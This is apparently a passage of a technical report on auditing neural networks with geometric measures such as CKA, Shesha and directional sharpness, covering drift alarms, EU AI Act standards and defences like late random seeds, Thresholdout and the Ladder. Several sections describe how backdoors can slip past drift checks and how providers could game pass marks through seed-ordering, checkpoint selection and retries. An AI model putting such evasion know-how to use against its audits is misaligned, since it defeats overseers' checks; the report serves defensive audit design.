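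Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong noise irrelevant to the task. If the shared representation has 10 dimensions and the auditor uses 1,000 inputs, the CKA between them can't be much higher than 0.1.

Using too few inputs causes the opposite error, making unrelated layers look similar. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that ordinary CKA tends towards 1, even for unrelated data, as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs. For random activations, its value is roughly D / (D + N), with D neurons and N inputs. One existing method for tracing a model's origin uses 200 inputs, at which two unrelated layers of 4,096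 neurons would score about 0.95. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that a debiased version of CKA largely removes this false similarity, so a standard should require that version.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the broadest comparison so far, tests 24 similarity measures on 14 architectures and seven data sets. Two of its six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether it can separate groups of models trained differently, for example on data with random labels or a planted shortcut. The last checks whether it rates layers as less similar when they are further apart in a network. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for vision.

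A measure that ranks high can still do poorly on a test that matters for an audit. On ImageNet photographs, CKA scored a perfect 1.00 at separating ResNet-18 networks by how much they relied on a planted shortcut. On BERT models, it scored 0.38 in the same test, while Jaccard similarity scored 0.64. Preprocessing can also change the score. When Klabunde and colleagues scaled the BERT representations to the same overall size, Procrustes distance scored 0.49 at separating models by how many of their training labels were random, compared with 0.86 without the scaling. An auditor should therefore choose the measure and its preprocessing to suit the kind of model and fault being checked.

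### Shesha, a canary for drift

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes a measure called Shesha as an early warning that a model is deteriorating. For each version of the model, Shesha computes the cosine distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then ranks the pairs by distance. The drift is 1 minus the correlation between the two rankings.

The name "Shesha" also covers an earlier measure, which compares two halves of a single model's neurons. *Geometric Stability* found a correlation of only −0.01 between that measure and CKA in one set of language experiments. A standard that required "Shesha" would have to specify which measure to use.

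Raju first compared 23 pairs of language models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Almost every pair was a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For each pair, he recorded final-layer activations on four sets of 50 prompts. Average drift was 25.1% measured by Shesha and 12.9% measured by debiased CKA. For the Llama models, the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%.

Raju describes Shesha as nearly twice as sensitive as CKA, but the two measures have different scales, so a larger number doesn't by itself show greater sensitivity. When Raju added random noise to 16 language models, Shesha measured about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much drift as CKA at every noise level. Scale could therefore explain much of the twofold gap, though not the fivefold gap for Llama.

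He also attributes Shesha's advantage to its sensitivity to rotation. The measure that splits the neurons in half is sensitive to rotation, but the drift formula isn't, because it uses distances over all the neurons, which rotation doesn't change.

The claim of earlier warning has the same problem. Raju added increasing noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors, and set the alarm at 5% drift. Shesha reached this level before CKA in 19 models and at the same time in the other seven. But at the noise level where Shesha averaged 5.4%, CKA averaged 3.9%, so a lower alarm level for CKA would have given a similarly early warning. The two measures tracked the loss of accuracy about equally well, with correlations of 0.927 for Shesha and 0.937 for CKA.

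Raju's abstract reports that Shesha raises one-sixth as many false alarms as Procrustes distance. Among small changes to language models that reduced accuracy by less than 1%, Procrustes flagged 44%, while Shesha and CKA each flagged 7.3%. (A figure caption gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha.) Much of this gap depends on the alarm level. When the level was set to allow 5% false alarms, Procrustes detected 85.4% of the harmful changes and Shesha detected 90.2%. The AUCs were 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. With only 124 observations, differences this small are weak evidence that one measure is better than another.

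### Setting the alarm level

An alarm level should come from updates that are known to be harmless, separately for each measure. An auditor could set it as follows.

1. Fix the inputs, prompt, layer, measure and preprocessing.
2. Make a set of routine updates to the approved model, for example by repeating its last round of fine-tuning with new seeds, by quantising it, or by fine-tuning it on a fresh batch of ordinary data.
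3. Give each updated model the full audit, and discard any that fail.
4. Measure the drift of the rest from the approved version, and set the alarm level at the highest value.
5. Make harmful updates too, such as planting a backdoor, and count how many stay below the alarm level.

The 1/(n + 1) rule for reference models applies here too. With 19 harmless updates, the next one of the same kind triggers a false alarm 5% of the time on average. With 99, the rate falls to 1%. The fifth step is necessary because a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that the test detects anything.

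The full audit in step 3 matters because retraining with a new seed isn't always harmless. The BERT copies, for example, differed widely in accuracy on examples where shortcuts fail. If the alarm level allowed for all of this variation, large differences in behaviour would go undetected. Raju counts a change as harmless if accuracy on one task stays about the same, and many backdoors would meet that test.

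Different kinds of update also need different levels, as Raju's figures for Shesha show.

| Update | Drift |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights to 8 bits | 0.74% or 2.1% |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 3.6% or 6.2% |
| Retraining on the same text without duplicates (one pair) | 10.6% |
| Instruction tuning (22 pairs) | 10.3% to 41.6% |

The main text and the appendix give different values for rounding, and the average drift from rounding to 4 bits exceeds a 5% alarm level only in the appendix. A single alarm level for every kind of update would have to be at least 41.6% for all the instruction-tuned models to pass. At that level, noise that reduced accuracy by 5% in the experiment on embedding models would not have raised an alarm, because it caused a drift of only 32.9%. Developers should therefore declare what kind of update they have made, and a major one such as instruction tuning should lead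 to a fresh audit whatever the drift.

The auditor should compare each new version with the last fully audited version, because small changes can add up unnoticed if each version is compared only with the one before it. If each of ten successive updates has a CKA of 0.99 with the version before it, the CKA between the first version and the last could in principle be as low as 0.15.

### Why small drift can hide a large change in behaviour

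Small changes barely lower CKA. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that if an update changes the centred table of inner products between inputs by a fraction ε of its size, CKA falls by at most 2ε². A change of 10% therefore lowers CKA by no more than 0.02. *AttnDiff* uses CKA to recognise whether one model derives from another, so it helps that the score stays high after fine-tuning, but an auditor looking for drift needs a score that falls when the model changes.

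A model's behaviour can depend on directions in which the activations vary little, like the second neuron in the earlier example. A small shift can also move many inputs across a decision boundary if they were already close to it. In both cases the change in geometry is small compared with the overall spread of the activations, which most of these measures use as their reference scale.

Measured drift also depends on which inputs and layers the auditor examines. A comparison on inputs without the trigger can miss a backdoor planted during an update. A comparison at one layer also misses changes made after that layer. If an update swaps the output weights and biases of the classes "cat" and "dog", the model labels every cat it used to classify correctly as a dog, yet CKA at the penultimate layer is exactly 1.

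Auditors should therefore run ordinary tests even when drift is low. They should compare the two versions' outputs on every update, including on inputs chosen to provoke the faults that matter. This comparison doesn't require white-box access. Other comparisons of activations may also be more informative than CKA. In experiments that reset or randomised individual layers, *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) found that CKA predicted the resulting accuracy less well than two other measures computed from data, activation disagreement and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

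## Keeping the test from being gamed

A faulty model can pass a geometric audit in two ways. The reported score may be false because the provider invented it, computed it on another model or picked convenient data. The other way is a hollow pass, in which the reported score is correct but the model still lacks the target property.

Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware can rule out false scores, but they don't prevent hollow passes, in which the score is accurate but the system behaves differently outside the test. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company had programmed its diesel engines to recognise a laboratory test and run differently during it. A tamper-proof meter in the laboratory would have recorded the same low emissions, because the emissions there really were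 low.

### Proving that a score is true

If the provider shares the weights and the training data, the auditor can compute the score directly, without cryptography. Tan and colleagues also consider a provider who shares the model but not the training data. A secure procedure for that case has four steps.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and the data. This is a short string computed from them. It is binding, so the provider can't swap the contents later, and it can also be hiding, so that the string reveals nothing about them.
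2. The auditor and the provider obtain a random seed, which determines the batches of data that the metric uses.
3. The provider computes the score and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights and data, with this seed, give a score no higher than τ.
4. The auditor checks the proof.

To construct the proof, the provider's software rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. ReLU doesn't fit this form, so proof systems typically handle it with a table of permitted inputs and outputs. In the proof system that Tan and colleagues have in mind, a cheating provider has at most a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of getting a false statement accepted.

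The provider should commit to its examples before the seed is drawn. Tan and colleagues require a public seed but do not specify this order. In their cost estimates, the seed shuffles the positions of the committed examples and the metric takes consecutive blocks as batches. A provider who already knew the seed could try listing the same examples in different orders, which would produce different batches, and commit to the order with the best score. Suppose a model's long-run score is 4, which is too high for the pass mark of 3, and the measurement error is 24%, as estimated earlier for ten rounds. The model would pass about 17% of the time with one ordering, but about 84% of the time with the best of ten orderings.

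Computing the seed from the commitment doesn't fully solve this. Each new ordering gives a new commitment and so a new seed, and the provider can privately try many orderings before publishing one. At 0.45 seconds per score, one machine could try about 190,000 a day. The seed should therefore include a random number that the provider can't predict or influence, such as one that the auditor publishes after receiving the commitment. If the provider withdraws after seeing the seed and commits again, the auditor should count that as a second attempt.

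### What the proof costs and what it assumes

Proving a score takes far less computation than proving that a provider carried out the whole training run correctly.

| Network | Proof of directional sharpness | Proof of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 24 minutes | 26,016 hours |
| AlexNet | 55 minutes | 63,830 hours |
| VGG-11 | 89 minutes | 118,671 hours |

The last figure is more than 13 years. Tan and colleagues estimated all six figures from the published proving times of Kaizen, a system that proves individual training steps, and did not time proofs of their own. They assumed that a SAM step takes twice as long to prove as an ordinary step, and they ignored the short time needed for computing the fluctuation at the end. The gap arises mainly because the training run amounts to about 484,000 ordinary steps and the metric to ten.

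The 89-minute proof also used batches of 8 images and five rounds, whereas the tests on faulty models used batches of 16 and ten rounds. If each step took the same time, a proof with those settings would take about 4.9 hours. Averaging over 25 seeds to reduce the measurement error near the pass mark would take about five days. These times are for small image classifiers, and Tan and colleagues give no estimate for a language model.

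Their scheme assumes that the committed data are authentic. They suggest ensuring this through trusted data sources, external authentication or additional proofs, but leave that work to others and explicitly exclude attacks in which the provider chooses or forges the data. Without this assumption, a provider could commit to 50,000 copies of one image. Every batch would be identical, so the sharpness would hardly fluctuate from one round to the next, and almost any model would probably get an excellent score, backed by a valid proof.

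Even if the data are authentic, the provider may not have trained the model on them. The statement covers a model, a dataset and a score, and it would be just as true of a model trained on other data. An auditor who needs to know that the model was trained on this dataset has to establish that separately.

The certified model also has to be the one in use. An auditor who holds the weights can compare them with the commitment, but a customer who only sends questions to a server can't. In principle, the provider could attach to each answer a proof that it came from the committed weights. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, such proofs are the most thoroughly studied part of the field.

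### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can also prevent false scores. A processor runs the audit program in an isolated area designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program, its inputs and its result, and the auditor checks the signature.

The main advantage is speed, because the processor does ordinary arithmetic instead of building a proof. A calculation that takes under a second on a normal graphics processor should take seconds rather than hours. The processor can also use the same floating-point numbers as the original software, which avoids the mismatched results a proof system could give for scores very close to τ.

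In return, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, the secrecy of its signing keys and the physical security of the machine. This is awkward if the machine is in the provider's own data centre, because the provider has the most to gain from tampering and has unlimited access to it. Running the audit at a third party's site would help, but the provider would then have to send the weights and data there in encrypted form. A zero-knowledge proof relies instead on mathematical assumptions and correct software, so it doesn't matter who owns the computer.

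The proof seems the better choice for small models when the stakes are high, but trusted hardware may be the only practical option for large models. Both still require authentic data and a seed drawn after the commitment.

### Why a true score can be hollow

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several mechanisms behind it. In their basic model, which closely resembles a pass mark, a regulator cares about a goal G but can only observe a metric M, and permits every state in which M reaches a threshold.

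Selection is the mildest way a score can become misleading. If the score M equals the quality G plus random noise, the states with the highest M tend to have both a high G and noise that raised their score, so their G is usually lower than their M. This can happen without any intent to cheat, as when a developer saves many checkpoints and submits the one with the best score.

Suppose lower scores are better, the pass mark is 3, and a faulty training run produces 20 checkpoints. Their long-run scores average 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each measurement adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores and errors follow bell curves, the lowest of the 20 measured scores will average about 1.9, well below the pass mark, but that checkpoint's long-run score will be about 3.6. Measuring it again with a new seed would usually give a failing score, which is another reason to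 draw the seed late.

Measuring again with a new seed removes only the luck in the measurement. Because the metric is only a proxy, a checkpoint can have a low average score over many seeds and still generalise badly. Selecting on the metric favours such checkpoints too, and more precise measurement doesn't prevent this. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to handle, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. An auditor could apply such a correction after using reference models to estimate how closely the metric tracks generalisation.

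Selection can also push the score outside the range where anyone has checked the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so its readings predict damage well only up to that speed. *Embedded Agency* warns that this kind of failure is often sudden.

An auditor can guard against gaming with a second limit. If the sound reference models score between 1 and 3, a model that scores 0.1 looks better than all of them, but the auditor can't tell what such a score means because no reference model scored that low. The standard should return "undecided" and require another kind of test. This will sometimes delay an unusually good model.

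The harm done by selecting on a metric depends on how often the metric is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. The strong form is more likely when very large discrepancies are not too rare. This is a problem for audits, because a few dozen reference models provide almost no information about rare, large discrepancies.

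The remaining mechanisms involve acting on the metric itself. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't affect what the students have learned but makes the grades useless as a measure of it. Rescaling a network's weights to lower its plain sharpness is much the same, and using a metric that is invariant to such rescaling prevents it. More generally, optimising a model against an internal measure can make that measure a less reliable indicator of the target property.

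Manheim and Garrabrant call the result adversarial when the person acting on the metric is not the regulator. They mention the story, possibly invented, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. The reward created a motive that had not existed before, and a pass mark does the same. Nearly all the evidence on geometric metrics comes from models whose makers had no reason to care about their scores, so the correlations may not hold once a certificate depends on those scores.

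### The one adaptive test

In one of the thirteen pairs described earlier, Tan and colleagues used what they call an adaptive, sharpness-aware backdoor attack. Directional sharpness separated the two models clearly, with a ratio of 0.016, compared with 0.217 for static sharpness.

Pengfei He and colleagues published the attack in 2024, before directional sharpness existed, so they can't have designed it to defeat this metric. Nobody has yet reported how directional sharpness performs against an attacker who knows the metric and the pass mark, as attackers would under a public standard.

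### Retries

Even a provider who understands nothing about the metric can benefit from trying again. If a test has a false-pass rate of 5% and the attempts are independent, the chance that a faulty model passes at least once in k attempts is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

For 14 attempts this comes to 51%.

| Attempts | False-pass rate 5% | False-pass rate 1% | False-pass rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
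| 5 | 23% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 4.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a backdoor leaves no trace in the metric, the model will pass the first time, and if the trace is obvious, it may fail every time. When all the attempts are alike and the provider learns nothing from them, this dependence makes the overall chance of passing lower than in the table. A provider who uses each result to improve the next attempt can raise that chance above the table's figure.

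The simplest defence is to limit the number of attempts and set the pass mark for the whole series. To keep the overall false-pass rate at 5% over 14 attempts, the rate for each attempt can be only about 0.37%. In the earlier example, where sound models score 2 on average and faulty ones 5, this would lower the mark from 3.36 to 2.32. A sound model would then fail its first attempt 37% of the time instead of 9%. Allowing three attempts instead of 14 would make each attempt much easier for honest providers to pass, and most of them need only one or two.

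A limit also requires a rule for what counts as a new model. Otherwise, a developer could get around the limit by making a trivial change to the weights or by having a subsidiary or contractor submit the model under another name.

A more serious problem is that limits cover only official attempts. If the metric, the data and the seed are known in advance, a provider can privately score a thousand checkpoints and submit the best one, and the auditor will record a single attempt. A limit therefore works only if the seed, the audit inputs or both stay unknown until submission.

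### Reusing secret audit data

Even when the audit inputs are kept secret, every published result reveals a little about them. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem with holdout sets, the data they set aside to check a finished model. If they adjust the model after each check, the holdout set gradually becomes training data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with data that contained no signal. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. An imaginary analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and built a classifier from the best 500. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set.

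Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that sits between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst asks it for the average of some quantity, such as the share of correct answers, and the program works as follows.

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
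3. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with noise added, and reduce a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported an accuracy close to the true one. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the attributes a real link to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. The experiment supports the method in practice, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it because they used a lower threshold and less noise than their proof requires.

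Thresholdout suits metrics that are averages over inputs and that no single input can change much, such as the share of responses that a deception probe flags. Directional sharpness doesn't meet these conditions, because it is the spread of a few logarithms, and one unusual batch can change it a lot.

SparseValidate, a second method by Dwork and colleagues, is a closer match for a pass/fail test. It answers any yes/no question about the holdout set, but it limits both the total number of questions and the number of times the rarer answer can come up. In an audit, the question would be whether a model passes on the secret inputs, and for faulty models the rarer answer should be yes.

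A provider who has only ever been told "fail" could have chosen the whole series of models in advance, because every answer was the same. The feedback has therefore given no advantage, and the chance that any of the models passes is at most the number of attempts times the pass rate for a single attempt. With 14 attempts at 0.37% each, that chance is at most about 5%, even if the provider plans every attempt carefully.

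The guarantee weakens quickly once the test has returned both passes and fails. If the budget allows two passes, the theorem allows the false-pass rate for the fourteenth question to be up to 106 times the original rate, which makes the guarantee useless unless the original rate is tiny. An auditor should therefore replace the secret inputs after a provider's first pass and reveal only the verdict until then.

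### The Ladder mechanism

Honest providers will want to know how far their model fell short, and they can't learn this if the auditor reveals only the verdict. Organisers of machine-learning competitions face the same conflict, because participants expect to see a score. Kaggle, a company that hosts these competitions, limits how often teams can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. It also ranks the final entries on a separate part of the test data whose scores it has not revealed.

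In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt propose releasing less information. A team sees a new score only if its error on the hidden data is lower than its previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it sees the old score again. This hides small, lucky improvements, so the team can't build on them. With a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a team could see its score improve at most about 20 times, however often it submitted.

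Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best reported score grows with the number of submissions k at most like

(log k / n)^(1/3)

where n is the number of hidden examples. With Kaggle's method, a determined participant can make it grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions thus multiplies the error by ten under Kaggle's method, until it reaches its natural limit, but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter.

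They also simulated such a participant, who submitted random answers to 4,000 hidden yes/no labels and combined the submissions that scored well. The combined answers were still no better than guessing on new data. Yet the score reported by Kaggle's method kept improving as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's improved only slightly. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition with 200 teams, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest teams, but it isn't evidence that they needed it, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

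Running one Ladder per team assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A provider with ten affiliated companies could therefore force an auditor to collect about ten times as much hidden data. An authority can at least require providers to disclose their affiliates, which is harder for a website with anonymous users.

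The reusable holdout and the Ladder keep the measured score close to what the model would score on fresh inputs of the same kind. If the metric is a poor proxy for the property being audited, the fresh score is just as misleading, so a model can still pass without having that property.

### Secrecy and reproducibility

Secret inputs make it harder to tailor a model to the test, but they also stop the provider and outside researchers from checking the result. A provider whose model fails can't tell whether the auditor made a mistake. This matters especially for geometric metrics, because small differences in the layer, the sample size or the software can reverse a verdict.

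An auditor can reduce this drawback in several ways. It can publish a commitment to the secret inputs before the first audit, which lets it show afterwards that nobody changed them to suit a particular provider. A second laboratory with access to the same inputs can repeat a disputed test. After retiring a set of inputs, the auditor can publish it so that anyone can recompute the old verdicts. Each replacement set needs its own calibration, since a different sample of inputs can shift the scores.

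The auditor can publish the code and a large pool of inputs from the beginning, but release the random seed that selects the sample only after the provider has committed to the model. Anyone with access to the model can then repeat the calculation exactly, and the provider can't tailor the model to a particular sample. The provider could still tailor it to the pool as a whole, so some inputs have to come from outside the pool.

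### Several metrics

Requiring a model to pass two different tests helps most when the tests miss different faulty models. If each test passes 5% of faulty models and their errors are independent, only 0.25% pass both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% pass both, so the second test removes only about half of the false passes. If the two tests miss the same models, the rate stays at 5%.

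Two metrics computed from the same activations or gradients are unlikely to have independent errors. Static and directional sharpness, for example, both use the gradient of the training loss. A geometric metric and a search for backdoor triggers have less in common, so they should complement each other better. Auditors would have to measure how often faulty models pass both tests. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is no higher than 0.25%, they would need to test 1,197 faulty models and find none that passes both.

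A correlation measured on ordinary models may also change when providers prepare for the tests. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores correlate. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, this changes one of the causes the scores share, so the correlation is likely to be lower afterwards. They add that using several metrics leads to much the same dynamics as using one.

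Requiring models to pass every test also causes more sound models to fail. If each of two tests wrongly fails 9% of sound models and the errors are independent, about 17% will fail at least one. Stricter thresholds on many metrics could mean that almost no models pass.

### A ban on training against the metric

A standard could forbid providers to train against the metric. This addresses the cause directly, but an auditor can't tell from the finished weights whether a provider complied. A low score may come from good training, deliberate optimisation of the metric or a lucky choice of checkpoint.

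It is also unclear what a ban on optimising for the metric should cover. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, the model trained with SAM generalised better and had a better score. Banning SAM would therefore rule out a useful training method, but exempting it would permit training closely related to the metric. Choosing among checkpoints by their score is another borderline case, since developers routinely use many measures to choose checkpoints.

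Enforcing the ban cryptographically would require the provider to prove each step of the training run. That proof would take an estimated 118,671 hours for VGG-11, and avoiding it was one of the main reasons for certifying a metric. Even then, the proof would cover only the run that produced the submitted model, not earlier runs that the provider discarded because of their scores.

A duty to disclose is easier to check. The provider would keep the logs and list the training objective, the measures that developers monitored during training, and the rule they used to choose the final checkpoint. An auditor could then give less weight to any metric on the list and more to tests that played no part in development. A provider could still lie, but records and witnesses could expose the lie, and an authority could then withdraw the certificate.

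## What regulators and standards bodies would need

To set a pass/fail threshold for a geometric measure, regulators would need a legal requirement that the threshold helps to meet and a written test method that gives the same result in different laboratories. The European Union's AI Act contains requirements broad enough to include such a test, but it doesn't specify threshold values. None of the metrics described so far has a test method this consistent.

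### Duties and dates in the AI Act

Most of the Act's technical duties concern high-risk systems. These include systems used in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement (Annex III), and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I). *Article 15* (text from the European Commission) requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. It sets no numerical threshold, but directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Recital 74* in the Act's preamble (text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya) ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art.

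Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to requiring a pass mark. Providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance, but the values depend on the system's purpose. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies a metric without an absolute acceptance threshold as a compliance gap under this article. In its scheme, "better than baseline" doesn't close the gap, and neither does a threshold that covers only the model and not the whole system. On that reading, neither a limit on drift from an approved version nor a pass mark for sharpness alone would be enough. The scheme has no official status.

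Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) concludes that Articles 15 and 55 in effect require resilience against disruptions of performance. A geometric metric could support a claim of resilience only if someone had shown that it predicts resilience.

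The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). The National Law Review reports that the duties for Annex III systems had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, and the date for Article 55 follows from the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

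| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 9 and 15, high-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 15, high-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The delay leaves time for trials. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by 2 August 2027 each member state must have at least one operational regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI systems. A regulator could run a geometric test in a sandbox alongside ordinary tests, without letting any approval depend on it.

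### Standards that describe procedures

EU product law usually states the result a provider must achieve and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Following such a standard is voluntary, but a provider who does so is legally presumed to have met the duty. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues report in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that the standard for accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still being drafted in January 2026. They expect it to cover how providers select, measure and document metrics, but to leave the choice of acceptable values to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies.

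The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, such as the proofs that Super-DeepG constructs for rotated images. Formal methods need the network's weights, but they prove properties of its outputs. The series therefore suits a proof of robustness better than a threshold on the shape of the activations.

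Checklists for the Act also tend to cover procedure. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a yes/no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if the test results were poor.

### Value choices in a threshold

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no technical standard can settle what counts as accurate enough, because the answer depends on which errors people are willing to accept. They identify four choices that affect the result: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold.

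An app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, might claim 99.8% accuracy. If one mole in 500 is a melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" has the same accuracy. Better programs differ in the errors they make. Suppose two of them examine 100,000 moles, of which 200 are melanomas.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 |
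| Accuracy | 94.98% | 98.94% |

Program B is more accurate, but A finds 40 more melanomas and raises 4,000 more false alarms. A is better for anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is worse than 100 false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people reject any such trade-off between a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service.

The threshold also depends on whether the app replaces or supplements existing care. If it replaces dermatologists' check-ups, they argue, it should outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower threshold may be enough. The same app could therefore be acceptable in one clinic but not in another.

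In a geometric audit, this value choice is harder to see. A hospital can debate how many melanomas a program may miss, but to debate whether directional sharpness should be below 3, it needs to know how often that limit would pass bad systems and fail good ones. A standard would therefore have to publish both rates along with the pass mark. Levy and Perl's two-stage procedure would have an authority choose the risk limit. Under the AI Act, most providers assess their own systems, so they will often choose it themselves. Their technical documentation must list and justify the accuracy metrics, so an inspector can at least challenge those.

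### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to turn the Act's explainability requirements into numbers. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, they scored ten methods for explaining a model's outputs. Their scoring connects a technical property to a legal duty, as a geometric standard would also have to do, although the methods they scored are not geometric metrics.

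They worked in four steps.

1. A legal expert read the Act's provisions on explanations and identified which properties each one requires. Article 86, for example, entitles people affected by certain decisions to a clear explanation, so the method must be faithful to the model, stable and concise.
2. The researchers gave each method a score from 1 to 5 on seven properties, based on published studies. ChatGPT proposed the first scores, and the researchers revised all of them.
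3. They averaged the scores within three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), with a weight of 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partly required one.
4. They averaged the categories, leaving out methods that explain the wrong thing, such as general trends where the law requires an explanation of one decision.

The three best methods for Article 86 were SHAP, Anchors and RuleSHAP. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the input features. Anchors finds a short if-then rule that nearly always gives the same prediction, and RuleSHAP builds rules using SHAP.

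| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Anchors came second even though it had the lowest possible score, 1 out of 5, for stability, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as mandatory under Article 86. Its short rules made up for explanations that can change from one run to the next. If a regulator set a pass mark of 0.65 on the overall score, Anchors would pass without meeting the stability requirement. A separate minimum for each mandatory property would prevent this. Any standard that averages several geometric metrics into one number has the same problem and would need the same minimums.

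Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 and the rankings stayed the same, but they did not vary the property scores, which are more subjective. They say the results indicate promising methods and do not prove compliance.

A single score also gives a developer little information about what to repair. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose that an automated compliance check should identify the defective part of a system and the provision it violates, so that someone can fix the defect. A developer couldn't tell from a sharpness score above the limit whether wrong labels, a backdoor or the choice of optimiser was responsible. Marino and Lane also consider a false finding of compliance especially harmful, because nobody then looks for the fault.

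### What a test method needs

The recital on accuracy also mentions legal metrology, the body of law on measuring instruments such as shop scales and electricity meters. A regulator can rely on a scale because its makers and inspectors follow a fixed method and know how large its errors can be. A standard for auditing models would also need a fixed method and known limits on error.

| Requirement | How far geometric measures have come |
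|---|---|
| Full specification | Directional sharpness has a formula and stated settings, but no pass mark |
| Repeatability within one laboratory | The participation ratio and CKA repeat if the activations are the same; directional sharpness varies with the seed |
| Agreement between laboratories | The studies described so far did not send the same models to several laboratories |
| Stated uncertainty | Rough formulas for sampling error, with few measurements to check them |
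| An owner who revises the method | Research teams publish the metrics, but no standards body maintains them |

A specification is complete if a second laboratory can follow it and get the same number. Spectral complexity and holonomy do not meet this condition, because their published formulas do not seem to match the published values. Directional sharpness comes closer, but a standard would still have to specify the arithmetic, the reference models and the source of the data.

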